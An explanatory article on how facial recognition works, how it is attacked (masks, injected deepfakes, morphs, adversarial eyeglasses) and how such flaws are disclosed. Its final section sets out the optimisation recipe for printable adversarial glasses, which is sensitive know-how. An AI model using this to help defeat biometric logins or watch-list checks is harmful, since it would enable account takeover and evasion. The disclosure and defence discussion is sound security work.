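# Finding and disclosing attacks on facial recognition and other machine vision systems

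## How these systems work, how they are attacked and what disclosure means

Facial recognition is the automatic recognition of people from images of their faces. People use it to unlock their phones, banks to open accounts for customers they never meet, border agencies to operate passport gates, and police forces to search collections of photographs. It is one use of machine vision, in which a model trained on many example images assigns a label or score to a new one. These models make mistakes, and people can also cause mistakes deliberately, using anything from a printed photograph to a change too slight for a human viewer to notice. Researchers, companies and test laboratories look for these weaknesses, and whoever finds one has to decide whom to tell, how much to say and when.

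### From camera to decision

Suppose a banking app prompts a customer to look at the phone's camera. The camera captures a short run of frames, and face-detection software finds the face in each frame and crops the picture around it. Liveness detection then checks whether a live person is in front of the camera. *Virtual camera detection* (Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues, 2025) describes checks that look for blinking, facial movement or depth. It places this step before recognition, so that only a genuine sample goes on to the comparison.

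A neural network then converts the face to a list of numbers, typically a few hundred, called a template. Two pictures of the same person should produce very similar templates, and pictures of different people very different ones (Jain, Deb and Engelsma, 2021, *Biometrics*). The system already holds a template for this customer from enrolment, when it first tied a face to the account. A matcher compares the new template with the stored one and gives the pair a similarity score.

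To turn the score into a decision, someone has to choose a match threshold, the score above which the system accepts two faces as the same person. If the bank sets it at 0.60, the customer who scores 0.72 gets in and the stranger who scores 0.31 does not. Light, pose, age and camera noise all affect the score, so any threshold will produce some errors. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between images of the same person that it wrongly rejects. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches, and lowering it does the reverse. At 0.75, the customer who scored 0.72 has to try again, and at 0.30, the stranger who scored 0.31 gets in.

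Operators usually favour a low false match rate, because a genuine user who is rejected can try again or log in another way. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives this reason in its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which set rules for logging in to government services. The guidelines require a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better for every demographic group, and recommend a false non-match rate below 5%.

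The best algorithms do far better than that on good photographs. NIST runs an ongoing public test, the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. Different products score on different scales, so a score of 0.60 may be strict in one and lax in another. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that the testers therefore set a separate threshold for each algorithm, at the point where it reaches a chosen false match rate. Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 face verification results reveal wide accuracy gaps across applications*, which covers the October and November 2026 rounds, reports that four developers tied for the lead on police booking photos. With the false match rate at 1 in 100,000, their false non-match rate was 0.20%, or 2,000 wrong rejections in a million genuine comparisons. Accuracy falls when the pictures are worse. In the September round, according to Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1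 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026), the leaders missed 0.06% of matches between two visa photos. When one of the pictures came from a kiosk, one newcomer missed 0.53% and the algorithms ranked behind it missed between 3.7% and 4%.

None of these figures measures resistance to attack. Ordinary accuracy tests use what the standards call zero-effort impostors, people who present their own faces and do nothing to resemble the target. NIST gives this as a reason to distrust the false match rate as a measure of security. A product can meet the 1-in-10,000 requirement and still accept the same well-made forgery every time.

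#### Searching a crowd

The banking app performs verification: it compares one face with one stored face, to confirm a claim of identity. Police and watch-list systems perform identification, in which the software compares one face with everybody in a gallery. (NIST treats the first as groundwork for the second. Singal (2026), in *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*, reports that developers new to its search tests must now first reach a minimum standard in verification.)

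The same error rate means something quite different in a search. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, a search of a million faces gives about 100 false matches, because the system makes a million comparisons and gets one in every 10,000 wrong. The formula in NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the chance that a search for someone who is not in the gallery returns at least one wrong person:

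$$1-(1-\text{FMR})^N$$

where FMR is the false match rate and N the number of faces in the gallery. With the numbers above the result is indistinguishable from 1. Search systems therefore need much stricter thresholds. NIST compares search algorithms at a setting where only 0.3% of such searches return a false match, as Biometric Update's *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy's multidimensionality* explains. To reach that in a gallery of a million, the formula requires a false match rate of about three in a billion.

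The formula assumes that a search is a series of separate comparisons. This is true of most algorithms, but NIST notes a significant minority that work differently. Some of these adjust the scores so that the false alarm rate stays flat as the gallery grows.

Errors of this kind do harm even without an attacker. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests that followed a face misidentification in the United States as of March 2026.

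### Where the attacks enter

An attacker can interfere at almost any point on this path, and the main families of attack differ chiefly in where they do so.

In a presentation attack, the attacker puts something false in front of the camera, which records it accurately. *Explainable Face Presentation Attack Detection via Ensemble-CAM* (2025) lists the usual materials: printed photographs, rigid and silicone masks, pictures and videos on a screen, accessories, false or natural facial hair, and make-up. Liveness detection exists mainly to catch these attacks, and laboratories test it against published standards.

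In an injection attack, the attacker feeds false images into the system without passing them through the real camera. *Principles of Designing Robust Remote Face Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2024) sorts these images into replayed recordings, deepfakes (synthetic video, often with one person's face laid over another's) and images with adversarial changes, which are the next family of attacks. The same paper finds injection most common where a cloud service checks faces sent from untrusted devices. A bank's server, for example, receives only a stream of pictures from the customer's phone, and a good deepfake can blink and turn its head on request. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues therefore treat the video's origin as separate from its content, with its own check alongside liveness detection.

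Adversarial examples target the trained model itself. They are inputs that someone has altered, often slightly, so that the model misclassifies them. Attackers usually calculate the alteration, as the section on laboratory attacks explains. *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition*, a survey by Vakhshiteh, Nickabadi and Ramachandra (2020), traces the discovery to work by Szegedy and colleagues in 2013 on image classifiers in general. It distinguishes two aims in attacks on face recognition. Impersonation makes the system mistake the attacker for one particular person, and dodging makes it mistake the attacker for anyone else. Dodging is easier, since any wrong answer will do. At the bank, impersonation has to raise a stranger's score above the 0.60 threshold, while dodging only has to lower a true match's score below it. Dodging is very useful to someone on a watch list but of little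 use to a thief at a bank login, where a failed match denies access.

Vakhshiteh and colleagues also distinguish attacks by what the attacker knows. In white-box testing the attacker has full knowledge of the model, while in black-box testing the attacker has access only to its inputs and outputs. Transfer, the success of an attack built on one model against a different model, narrows the gap between the two. An attacker who can't see inside a commercial product can train a substitute model, work out the alteration on it and then try that alteration on the product. Transfer also matters for disclosure, because a researcher who publishes a method that works on a freely available model may be publishing one that works on products the researcher has never tested.

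Morphing attacks usually happen at enrolment. A morph is a photo blended from pictures of two people so that it matches both. If a passport office accepts the morph, both people can pass the border comparison on the same passport, even when the system works as designed.

These families overlap. Some adversarial alterations work as physical objects, which makes them presentation attacks as well, and an injected video can carry an adversarial change. *Ghost Attack* (2026) presents a method as falling between the existing definitions. In the paper's experiments, the method got past face matching, morph detection and presentation attack detection at the same time, with a success rate of up to about a third. Those experiments used a false match rate of 5%, which is 500 times the 1 in 10,000 that NIST requires, so the success rate is weak evidence of how the method would perform against a strictly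 configured product. The paper is stronger evidence that an attack can fall between categories, so a vendor that tests each check separately, against the attack it was built for, can miss an input that gets past all of them.

Other image classifiers share the weakness, because engineers build them from the same kinds of network and train them the same way. Vakhshiteh and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that misreads an altered road sign, endangering its passengers and everybody nearby. A sign reader has no enrolled user and no liveness check, and it has to act on whatever its camera captures. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that has handled reports of software flaws since 1988, had no single vendor to notify and issued a public warning, VU#425163. It covers every classifier that learns by gradient descent, the standard procedure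 of adjusting a model's internal numbers step by step to reduce its errors.

### What coordinated disclosure involves

Most flaws have a vendor, and there is a customary way to report them to that vendor. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, first published by CERT/CC in 2017, is the fullest description of the practice. It defines a vulnerability broadly, as conditions or behaviour that let somebody violate a security policy, whether or not the policy is written down. Under this definition, a bank's system has a vulnerability if someone can use a mask to get into a stranger's account, even if the code does what its programmers intended.

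The finder discovers the flaw and usually reports it too. The vendor makes or maintains the product. The guide adds the deployer, who has to install the fix. In the banking example, the vendor might be a specialist company that sells face-matching software, with the bank as the deployer. A coordinator is a third party that helps the others work together. One organisation can have several of these roles, such as a cloud company that writes and runs its own face service.

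Coordinated vulnerability disclosure means telling the affected vendor first, allowing time for a fix, then publishing. When all goes well it runs roughly like this:

1. The finder discovers the flaw and documents it well enough for someone else to reproduce it.
2. The finder reports it privately to the vendor.
3. The vendor confirms that the report is correct, acknowledges it quickly and gives a date for the fix. Both sides agree to publish on the same day.
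4. The vendor writes the fix. The finder may test it, and the two exchange drafts of what they intend to publish. Business customers who build on the product sometimes get the fix early.
5. Vendor and finder publish their advisories, which explain the problem and how to obtain the fix.

During the fourth or fifth step, the flaw normally receives a CVE number, which identifies one known vulnerability in a public catalogue. Without it, two advisories about the same flaw can appear to describe different flaws. Some vendors are authorised to issue the numbers for their own products; otherwise the finder or the vendor asks the CVE programme for one. The US National Vulnerability Database then adds its own entry, with a severity score.

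After a flaw is published, deployers still have to install the fix. How long that takes depends on the product. The operator of an online face service can update its model for all customers at once, whereas a door terminal may need new firmware or a technician to replace it. However, CERT/CC notes that when operators fix a live service directly, the flaw is less likely to become public. So a scarcity of published reports about a face service is weak evidence that nobody has found a flaw in it.

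Finders go to a coordinator when the vendor does not answer, when many vendors share the flaw, or when the two sides dispute whether it exists. CERT/CC is one such coordinator. It checks the report, contacts the vendor and by default plans to publish 45 days after its first attempt at contact. If the vendor never replies, CERT/CC sends a reminder, tries to warn other companies that depend on the product, and then publishes. The finder remains free to publish at any time.

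The embargo is the agreed period between the private report and publication, and people argue about its length more than about anything else in the process. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Timing* does not give a correct length. Complicated flaws take longer to fix, as do those that involve many companies. Conference dates also have a large influence, because speakers want to present new attacks. Good reasons to publish early include evidence that criminals are already using the flaw, or a vendor's denial that it exists. A vendor that is making honest progress can reasonably ask for more time, particularly where lives depend on the product. An embargo binds only those who agreed to it, and somebody else may find the same flaw at any time, so CERT/CC advises all parties to be ready to end the embargo at once if the flaw becomes known.

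Some vendors also run a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for valid reports. When CyberScoop covered the guide's first edition, it mentioned similar programmes at the US Defense Department and the General Services Administration. A bounty gives people a reason to report a flaw, but whether to make the flaw public is a separate decision.

### The alternatives

A finder can also say nothing. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* says the usual reason for silence is the hope that attackers will not find the flaw themselves, and that some vendors also want to avoid bad press. Nobody knows how often attackers fail to find these flaws, because the flaws are kept secret. A vendor may instead fix the flaw and tell only its customers, which works if it can reach them all.

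Full disclosure, at the other extreme, means publishing everything immediately, often with a working demonstration and sometimes without warning the vendor. Its defenders argue that users deserve to know what they have bought, that publicity forces vendors to act, and that other researchers can only verify a result they can reproduce. The drawback is that attackers have the method before users have a fix.

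Limited disclosure is a compromise: the problem is announced and users are told enough to protect themselves, but the technical detail is withheld until the fix is out. CERT/CC is wary of announcements that only hint at a flaw because, in its experience, skilled people can often find one once they know which feature of which product contains it. Secrecy after the fix is out can also discourage deployers from installing it. Updating takes effort, and CERT/CC observes that they are far less likely to install an update that does not mention the flaw it repairs.

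People in the field used to call coordinated disclosure "responsible disclosure", and some still do. CERT/CC dropped the phrase because vendors used it to criticize finders who published before a fix existed, and finders used it to criticize vendors who took too long to produce one.

### Why biometrics raise the stakes

A company that loses its customers' passwords can tell them to choose new ones, which soon makes the stolen list mostly useless, but it can't give them new faces. Some technical schemes store a face in a form the operator can cancel and replace, though NIST considers their availability limited. The stored lists of numbers, or templates, are also a target. Jain and colleagues list as an open security problem the possibility that a thief could use a stolen template to reconstruct an image of its owner.

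Anyone can photograph a face in the street or copy one from the internet, and NIST does not count biometric characteristics as secrets. The security of a face login therefore depends on the liveness check and on confidence that the picture came from a real camera. An attack that defeats both checks may work against every customer whose photograph the attacker can get. NIST therefore allows biometrics only in combination with a physical device that the user holds. It also requires presentation attack detection for faces, limits the number of failed attempts and requires the service to offer a login that doesn't use biometrics.

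That last rule matters for disclosure. One argument for rapid publication is that users who know about a flaw can protect themselves. A user who learns that a bank's face check is broken can switch to another method if the bank offers one, but otherwise can only wait for the vendor to fix it. However, keeping a flaw secret protects users less than it appears to, because the main thing an attacker needs is a picture of the victim, which is often already public.

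## Can a flaw in a trained model be handled like a software bug?

Coordinated disclosure assumes that the finder can describe the flaw, that some vendor is responsible for it, and that the vendor can write a fix. This is true for most software bugs. For example, a programmer forgets to check the length of an input, every copy of version 3.2 contains the mistake, and version 3.3 corrects it. A face matcher that mistakes a man in patterned glasses for somebody else is a harder case, because there may be no mistake in its code. Its behaviour comes from a huge collection of numbers set during training, and its engineers may not know which of them to change. The same glasses may also cause errors in rival companies' matchers. And since every matcher makes some false matches, the vendor could reply that this is just one of them.

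### A warning about an algorithm

CERT/CC met these difficulties in March 2020, when it published VU#425163, its public warning about classifiers trained by gradient descent.

CERT/CC defines the flaw mathematically. Let $x$ be a photograph, written as a list of numbers, and $y$ its correct label. A network $f$ with internal settings $\theta$ assigns a label to $x$, and a loss function $L$ measures how wrong the label is. Ideally, training would find the settings with the smallest average loss:

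$$\theta_{\star}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,L\bigl(f(\theta,x),\,y\bigr)$$

That search is usually too hard, so gradient descent looks for settings $\hat\theta$ that are good enough. CERT/CC's claim is that for any network trained this way, someone can find a second picture $x'$, within a distance $\epsilon$ of the first, such that

$$f(\hat\theta,x)=y\quad\text{but}\quad f(\hat\theta,x')=y'$$

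where $y'$ is an arbitrarily different label. CERT/CC calls $\epsilon$ "arbitrary", which is too strong if it means "as small as you like". Unless a picture lies exactly on the border between two labels, some changes are too small to push it across. The claim makes more sense if $\epsilon$ is a budget fixed beforehand, such as the largest change a human viewer would overlook.

An attacker can make facial recognition report a chosen identity across many photographs and in different lighting by using specially made eyeglass frames or altering the source photo. Stickers on a closed road course made a Tesla change lanes (the section on products covers the Tesla tests). In the cases CERT/CC knew of, working out such an attack took from seconds to weeks on ordinary computers.

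CERT/CC notified no vendors because the note describes no specific instance of the problem. It would have struggled to list the affected vendors anyway, since companies do not usually reveal which learning algorithms they use. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) calculates a severity score out of ten from answers about how an attacker reaches a flaw and what damage follows. All of those answers are blank in this note, so its score of zero does not mean the flaw was judged harmless.

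CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution, so it recommended two general defences. The first is adversarial training, which adds attack examples to the training data so that the model learns to label them correctly. This makes attacks much harder but does not guarantee that they will fail. The second is defence in depth, which surrounds the model with other protections so that an attacker cannot succeed just by fooling the model. CERT/CC rejected defences that clean up the image before it reaches the model or hide the model's gradients, because they fail against an attacker who knows about them.

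This warning is sound but hard to use. A bank that reads it learns that its face login probably has a weakness, but not whether a thief could exploit it.

### What a CVE number would change

VU#425163 is CERT/CC's own reference number, and the note has no CVE number. Later that year, three of its four authors used a thought experiment to consider whether it should have one. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) asked what would happen if learning algorithms, and then individual trained models, could receive CVE numbers.

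Whether a flaw gets a CVE number has practical consequences. When US government rules require agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean listed in the National Vulnerability Database, which accepts only flaws with CVE numbers. Commercial scanning tools similarly identify a product's version and look up its CVE numbers.

Spring and colleagues followed two cases through the six stages of vulnerability management. They used VU#425163 as the case for the algorithm and an imaginary entry, "CVE-tee", as the case for the trained model. CVE-tee was based on a T-shirt: Xu and colleagues had designed a printed pattern that hid its wearer from Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2, two programs that detect people in pictures, both trained on a public image collection called COCO.

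Treating model flaws as software vulnerabilities would change little about how they are discovered, except that a large research community would now count as vulnerability finders. One list already had more than 1,900 papers on attacks of this kind since 2014. The harder problem is counting the flaws. Under CVE rules, flaws get separate numbers if they can be fixed independently, so two web browsers with the same type of mistake get two numbers. A flaw in gradient descent would get one number, which would apply to every model trained with it. If models got their own numbers, every new release would arrive with at least one unresolved entry, because no model had yet withstood an attacker who knew its defences. One estimate was several hundred model entries a year at most, compared with about 20,000 CVE numbers issued in 2019.

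Report intake includes deciding how urgent a report is. CVSS scores the reasonable worst case, which can be severe for an algorithm because it can be used in almost any product. One paper assumed a remote attacker who needs no account or help from the user and can make a car crash. This gave the flaw the maximum score of 10.0, while its official note lists zero. The paper concluded that the scoring system was probably at fault. Scoring a single model instead of the algorithm would not help much. A T-shirt that hides its wearer from the model would still score above 9, even though hiding from a shop's visitor counter matters far less than hiding from a car.

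**Analysis** requires a security team to know whether it has the vulnerable algorithm or model. Companies already have trouble tracking the software libraries in their products, and hardly any keep an inventory of learning algorithms. Vendors might also refuse to say which algorithms they use, on the grounds that these are trade secrets. Models are easier to track because a released model can have a version and a file, but people copy, retrain and reimplement popular ones, and somebody has to decide which of the resulting models count as the same product.

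At the coordination stage, nobody would know whom to contact. The researchers who found the problem published it years ago and would wonder why it needed a CVE number now. Assigning one could also hurt research, because some academics might see a CVE entry as criticism of their work and stop sharing their models.

Security researchers mostly notify vendors of a flaw before publishing it. Machine learning researchers mostly publish without notice, so a company could learn of an attack on its product at the same time as everyone else. Spring and colleagues were almost certain that these customs would conflict when disclosing flaws in trained models, but they declined to predict which would prevail.

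The last step is **response**, when someone applies the fix. A scanner can't detect which algorithm a proprietary product contains, so the number assigned to a flaw might never lead anyone to a vulnerable system. Even if it did, the owner might have no fix to install. In the paper's more hopeful version, owners would discover how many vulnerable systems they had and reconsider whether they needed them or had protected them well enough.

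VU#425163 qualified for a CVE number under a literal reading of the rules then in force. The rules called for a single number when nobody can use a specification or function securely, and MD5, a broken cryptographic algorithm, had set a precedent by receiving one. Yet several of CERT/CC's own analysts preferred to list the problem in Common Weakness Enumeration, a separate catalogue of general types of mistake. It already had an entry, CWE-1039, for recognition systems that handle adversarial inputs badly. The analysts objected that nobody owns gradient descent, that many models never receive input from an attacker, and that many organisations require their staff to fix anything with a CVE number promptly. The last objection seems the most serious in practice, since staff can't meet a deadline for a fix that does not exist. The paper makes no final recommendation.

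### One pattern, several places to stop it

A number for a particular model does have one clear advantage, which is that the advice can be specific. Suppose a warehouse has a camera at its entrance and an alarm that sounds when the software detects a person. An intruder arrives in the T-shirt. There are places to intervene all along the route from the doorway to the decision. Spring and colleagues suggest all of those below except retraining the model, which is the adversarial training that CERT/CC recommends:

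- **The environment.** The warehouse can require a uniform and have a guard enforce it, so that nobody gets near the camera in a patterned shirt.
- **The sensor.** An infrared camera responds to heat, and a shirt that produces a deceptive heat pattern is much harder to make than a printed one.
- **Software before the model.** A filter can try to remove the pattern from the picture, or a monitor can look for it and raise a warning.
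- **The model.** The developer can retrain it with examples of the pattern.
- **Software after the model.** The alarm can depend on other evidence as well, such as a door sensor, so that one wrong answer does less damage.

Most of these measures are outside the model developer's control. The warehouse sets the dress code, an installer chooses the camera, and the model may be a free download from a university. The deployer may therefore have to devise the fix as well as install it, and if a private report goes only to the developer, the people best able to act on it may not see it.

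An advisory that explains the filter also helps attackers design around it, if CERT/CC is right that such defences fail once attackers know about them. Knowing about infrared cameras and uniforms, by contrast, doesn't make them much easier to defeat.

NIST requires a face login to also use a physical device, which guards against the last step of an attack. The glasses may still fool the face matcher, but the thief also needs the customer's phone.

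### Extend the old process or build a wider one?

Some people want to treat these flaws as a difficult kind of cybersecurity problem. Jim Dempsey and Andy Grotto argued for this in a 2021 working paper, *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*. They observed that too many organisations were adopting machine learning without knowing its vulnerabilities, and proposed applying existing disclosure and management policies to it. They aimed to reduce the risk, since some weaknesses had no known fix.

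A workshop in July 2022 reached a similar view. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and a Stanford programme invited security staff, machine learning researchers, lawyers and officials. Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, reported the discussion and set out four differences from ordinary bugs:

1. The flaw comes from an interaction between the training data and the training method, so it is hard to predict before training is finished.
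2. A patch may require retraining. This can be expensive, can make the model worse at its normal work, and is sometimes not feasible at all.
3. Flaws can be short-lived or local. Some companies retrain continuously, and others adjust a separate copy for each device, so neither an attack nor a defence necessarily carries over.
4. People disagree about what counts. Someone in sunglasses makes facial recognition less reliable, and hardly anybody would call that an attack.

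The participants did not think these differences justified a separate process. They expected companies to leave systems with known flaws in service more often and to rely on measures that limit the damage. The experts reached this view by consensus and did not test the process. Their view was also not independent of the earlier work, because one of the organisers, Jonathan Spring, had helped write both the CERT/CC note and the thought experiment.

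The other camp thinks the definition of a vulnerability is too narrow. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) propose a process for "flaws", which they define as unexpected model behaviour outside its defined intent and scope. This definition covers unfair treatment of a demographic group as well as attacks. It also requires the vendor to state the model's purpose, which would go in a public document called an extended model card, along with the model's expected error rates and the known problems that the vendor will not fix within the next year.

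A finder would then submit sample inputs with the outputs the model should not have produced. The vendor checks whether the samples support the report, and then whether the behaviour violates the card. If the vendor rejects the report, the finder can appeal to an independent panel, which may examine confidential data the vendor does not want to show the finder. If a report is upheld, the system keeps the samples and reruns them on later versions, because retraining can bring an old flaw back.

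Cattell and colleagues use a spam filter to explain the difference between a mistake and a flaw. A report that the filter missed one email is almost useless, and even thousands of missed emails may need only a routine update, but a simple method that gets any email past the filter is worth reporting. By the same reasoning, if the patterned glasses work whenever their owner puts them on, they are a method of attack, and a vendor would be wrong to dismiss them as an ordinary false match.

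#### A bug in the camera software

Suppose a laptop's face login accepts pictures from any device that announces itself as a camera. An attacker plugs in a gadget that sends a stored image of the owner, and the laptop unlocks. (Researchers found a flaw of roughly this kind in Microsoft's Windows Hello, which the section on products describes.)

The face model is working correctly here, since it receives a picture of the owner and recognises the owner. The fault is in the software that trusted the gadget. It has an affected version, a responsible company and a possible patch, such as accepting only cameras the company has approved, which is everything ordinary disclosure requires. Dempsey and Grotto's approach handles it without adaptation. The wider process could handle it too, as it has a category for faults in the infrastructure around a model, but it adds little. Its form for sample inputs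 and wrong outputs is a slight hindrance, because the model's output is correct.

#### Glasses that fool several matchers

Suppose a researcher prints glasses that make one company's matcher accept the wearer as a chosen customer, and finds that they also work on two rival matchers. Much of the existing practice for handling software bugs still applies. The researcher can report the flaw privately to all three companies, and they can agree on a publication date. The companies may retrain their matchers, raise their match thresholds or tell customers to take off their glasses.

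An embargo on publishing an attack is awkward when the flaw is in a trained model, because the vendor may never finish a patch. Retraining may stop one pair of glasses designed to fool the system while another pair still works, and it isn't obvious whether the second pair exploits a new flaw or the old one. CERT/CC's default of 45 days at least sets a date for publication. A company whose matcher the researcher never tested won't learn of the attack until then.

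The vendors could fairly ask for evidence that the glasses work outside the laboratory. CSET's *Securing AI* criticizes machine learning exploits because they tend to ignore practical obstacles such as changing light, noisy data and additional sensors. It concludes that people who disclose these flaws should make more effort to supply a working exploit. For the glasses, that would mean tests with a real camera and a live wearer, since an edited photograph is much weaker evidence.

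Under the wider process, the panel judges reports against the card. One sample statement from Cattell and colleagues says that "L2 norm adversarial examples" are a known vulnerability and that nobody should use the model for sensitive applications. (The L2 norm measures the total size of the change to the pixels.) A bank that read this would usefully learn not to buy the product for logins. But a vendor could also use such a statement to rule out a class of embarrassing reports, and the panel can't do much about a card that promises very little. A "common use" clause is a partial remedy, because it brings widespread uses into scope even if the vendor never planned for them. Wording would cause disputes as well. Glasses make a large change to a small part of the picture, and a panel might have to decide whether an exclusion written for slight changes covers them.

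The two camps also disagree about how much adversarial examples matter. Cattell and colleagues say people often give them low priority because simple measures such as JPEG compression can defeat them and physical versions are hard to carry out. CERT/CC says this kind of processing fails against an attacker who expects it. Both claims can be true, since compression may defeat an attack that wasn't designed to survive it. A company that protects bank accounts should plan for an attacker who expects compression.

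Neither process finds the fourth company. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposes a way to fill that gap for general-purpose AI, where a flaw in one system often appears in similar ones. Finders would send a standard report to a central body, which would pass it to everyone affected. FLARE-AI, a reporting system covered in the section on vendor policies, is an attempt at something similar. A central body would still need to know which companies to alert. Makers of face matchers rarely disclose their algorithms, so it might have to alert them all.

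For the glasses, the most useful arrangement is probably to use the existing process to decide whom to tell and when, and to add a written statement of what the product should withstand and a set of samples for retesting. The wider process has been tested less in practice. AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration*, a page by one of the process's designers, describes it as mostly untested and says that a public red-team event was trying out parts of it.

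### From theory to practice

CERT/CC's parent institute set up a team for AI security incidents in the summer of 2023. Two of its leaders, Lauren McIlvenny and Gregory Touhill, presented their early lessons at the 2024 RSA security conference, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* (2024). CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response*, part of its disclosure guide, describes the practical difficulties in more detail. Analysts can often observe a model's inputs and outputs, but even its developers may not understand how it gets from one to the other. A product built on somebody else's model can be hard to update. Many new vendors are unprepared for reports from strangers, and CERT/CC compares their reactions to the stages of grief, starting with denial and anger. It adds that in conversations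 with the AI community, it is not always clear what "fixing" a vulnerability would mean.

The rules for assigning CVE numbers have become more open since the thought experiment, and a flaw is no longer excluded merely because it involves AI. A new version of the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) took effect that August. At a workshop in October, the CVE Program (2024) presented technology-neutral assignment as one of the three biggest changes, describing it as "Open season on cloud! And AI! Anything!" The CVE Program's *CVE CNA Workshop Session Summaries 2024* (2024) also stress the role of judgement, so it remains unclear whether the glasses would qualify for a CVE number.

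A working group has been trying to decide which model flaws can be handled like software bugs. In January 2025 it was still drafting guidance for the CVE Board (2025), which oversees the CVE programme. By October it had a draft playbook covering problems such as malicious instructions hidden in text and unsafe methods of loading model files. The group told the Board that most issues arise in the applications built around models rather than in the models.

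*Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, goes further. It argues that a model tricked into a wrong label is still doing what its training made it do, and that the fault lies with the application that let the attacker's input through unchecked. NVIDIA would ask whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaches security, and whether the problem is specific enough to that model for a CVE number to help users find and fix it. It expects the answer to both to be "no" in almost every case. It makes an exception for backdoors, where somebody has poisoned the training data so that the model misbehaves when its input contains a secret trigger. Users can identify those corrupted weights and replace them.

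NVIDIA's second question is a good test, and the glasses that fool three companies' matchers fail it. The first is less convincing for facial recognition, because telling people apart is the security function, so a matcher that accepts an impostor has failed at its intended task. There is also an awkward precedent in CVE-2019-8760, which Spring and colleagues found had been assigned to a flaw in Apple's Face ID. Apple said it had fixed the flaw by "improving Face ID machine learning models". It released no details, so outsiders can't tell how closely the flaw resembled the one the glasses exploit. Still, the flaw was in a named product, Apple accepted responsibility and shipped an improved model, and the ordinary process worked.

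Other companies have set different limits. OpenAI (2025) issues CVE numbers for flaws in software it distributes, but its policy excludes undesirable model behaviour, and it generally does not reserve numbers for problems on its own servers. If a cloud facial recognition service adopted the same policy, even a conventional bug on its servers would usually not get a number.

By the summer of 2026 the programme was more concerned about the large number of ordinary software bugs that AI tools were finding. CVE Program's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) describes a July forum on the subject, for which more than 700 people registered. Participants wanted better data and more help for the people who fix bugs, but reached no clear consensus on broader changes to the programme.

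## Laboratory attacks on research models

Many attacks on facial recognition start in a university laboratory. Researchers download a face matcher or train one themselves, calculate an attack, and try it on a few volunteers in front of a camera. This puts nobody's account at risk and requires no company's permission. Researchers can also inspect the model's internals, which makes attacks much easier to find. However, a bank or an airport may run a quite different model, so the findings may not apply there.

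### Calculating the change

Where training adjusts a model's internal settings, an attacker leaves them alone and adjusts the picture. Let $x$ be a photograph of the attacker, $t$ the person the attacker wants to pass for, and $d$ the change to the photograph. The attacker looks for

$$\min_{d}\ L\bigl(f(x+d),\,t\bigr)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|d\|\le\epsilon$$

where $f$, $L$ and $\epsilon$ are the model, the loss and the limit on the change, as in CERT/CC's definition. The loss is now small when the model is confident that it sees $t$. To dodge recognition, the attacker puts their own identity in place of $t$ and makes the loss as large as possible.

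Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, describe the usual way to solve this, which is gradient descent on the picture. The gradient has one number for each pixel value, showing whether a slight increase in that value would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. The attacker moves every pixel a small step in the helpful direction, recalculates the gradient and repeats, perhaps a thousand times:

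$$d_{i+1}=\text{Proj}_{\epsilon}\bigl(d_i-\alpha\,g_i\bigr)$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient, scaled to a standard length, and $\alpha$ is the step size. Proj trims the total change back to the limit whenever a step takes it over. Calculating the gradient directly requires the model's internal settings, so this is a white-box attack.

Face matchers compare templates, so researchers build the loss from similarity scores. In *Accessorize in the Dark*, Cohen and Sharif found that dodging worked best when they lowered the wearer's similarity to his or her own stored picture and raised the similarity to whichever other person was closest at each optimisation step. For impersonation, they also penalised similarity to anyone in the gallery who scored above the target or only slightly below, which left a margin in case the attack printed imperfectly.

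### Making it survive a printer

Printing and photographing an image can easily erase a change that fools a facial recognition system on a computer. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues computed attacks that could alter any pixel of the face, and all of them succeeded. The average change was 1.7 on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 255. But printing and scanning such a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9, which would have obscured the change.

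They therefore confined the change to a pair of eyeglass frames and let the colours there be as strong as necessary. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, write the picture of a person wearing such an object as

$$x'=(1-M)\cdot x+M\cdot p$$

where $p$ is the printed pattern and $M$ is a mask, equal to 1 on the glasses and 0 everywhere else. The frames covered about 6.5% of the picture.

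The pattern also had to work when the wearer moved. Sharif and colleagues looked for one pattern that worked across a whole set $X$ of photographs of the wearer, and shifted and tilted the frames slightly at each step. Two further terms dealt with the equipment. Total variation, $TV$, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, because cameras do not capture very abrupt changes of colour accurately. The non-printability score, $NPS$, is high for colours the printer can't produce, which the researchers identified by printing a palette and photographing it. The full problem was

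$$\min_{p}\ \sum_{x\in X}L\bigl(f(x'),t\bigr)+\kappa_1\,TV(p)+\kappa_2\,NPS(p)$$

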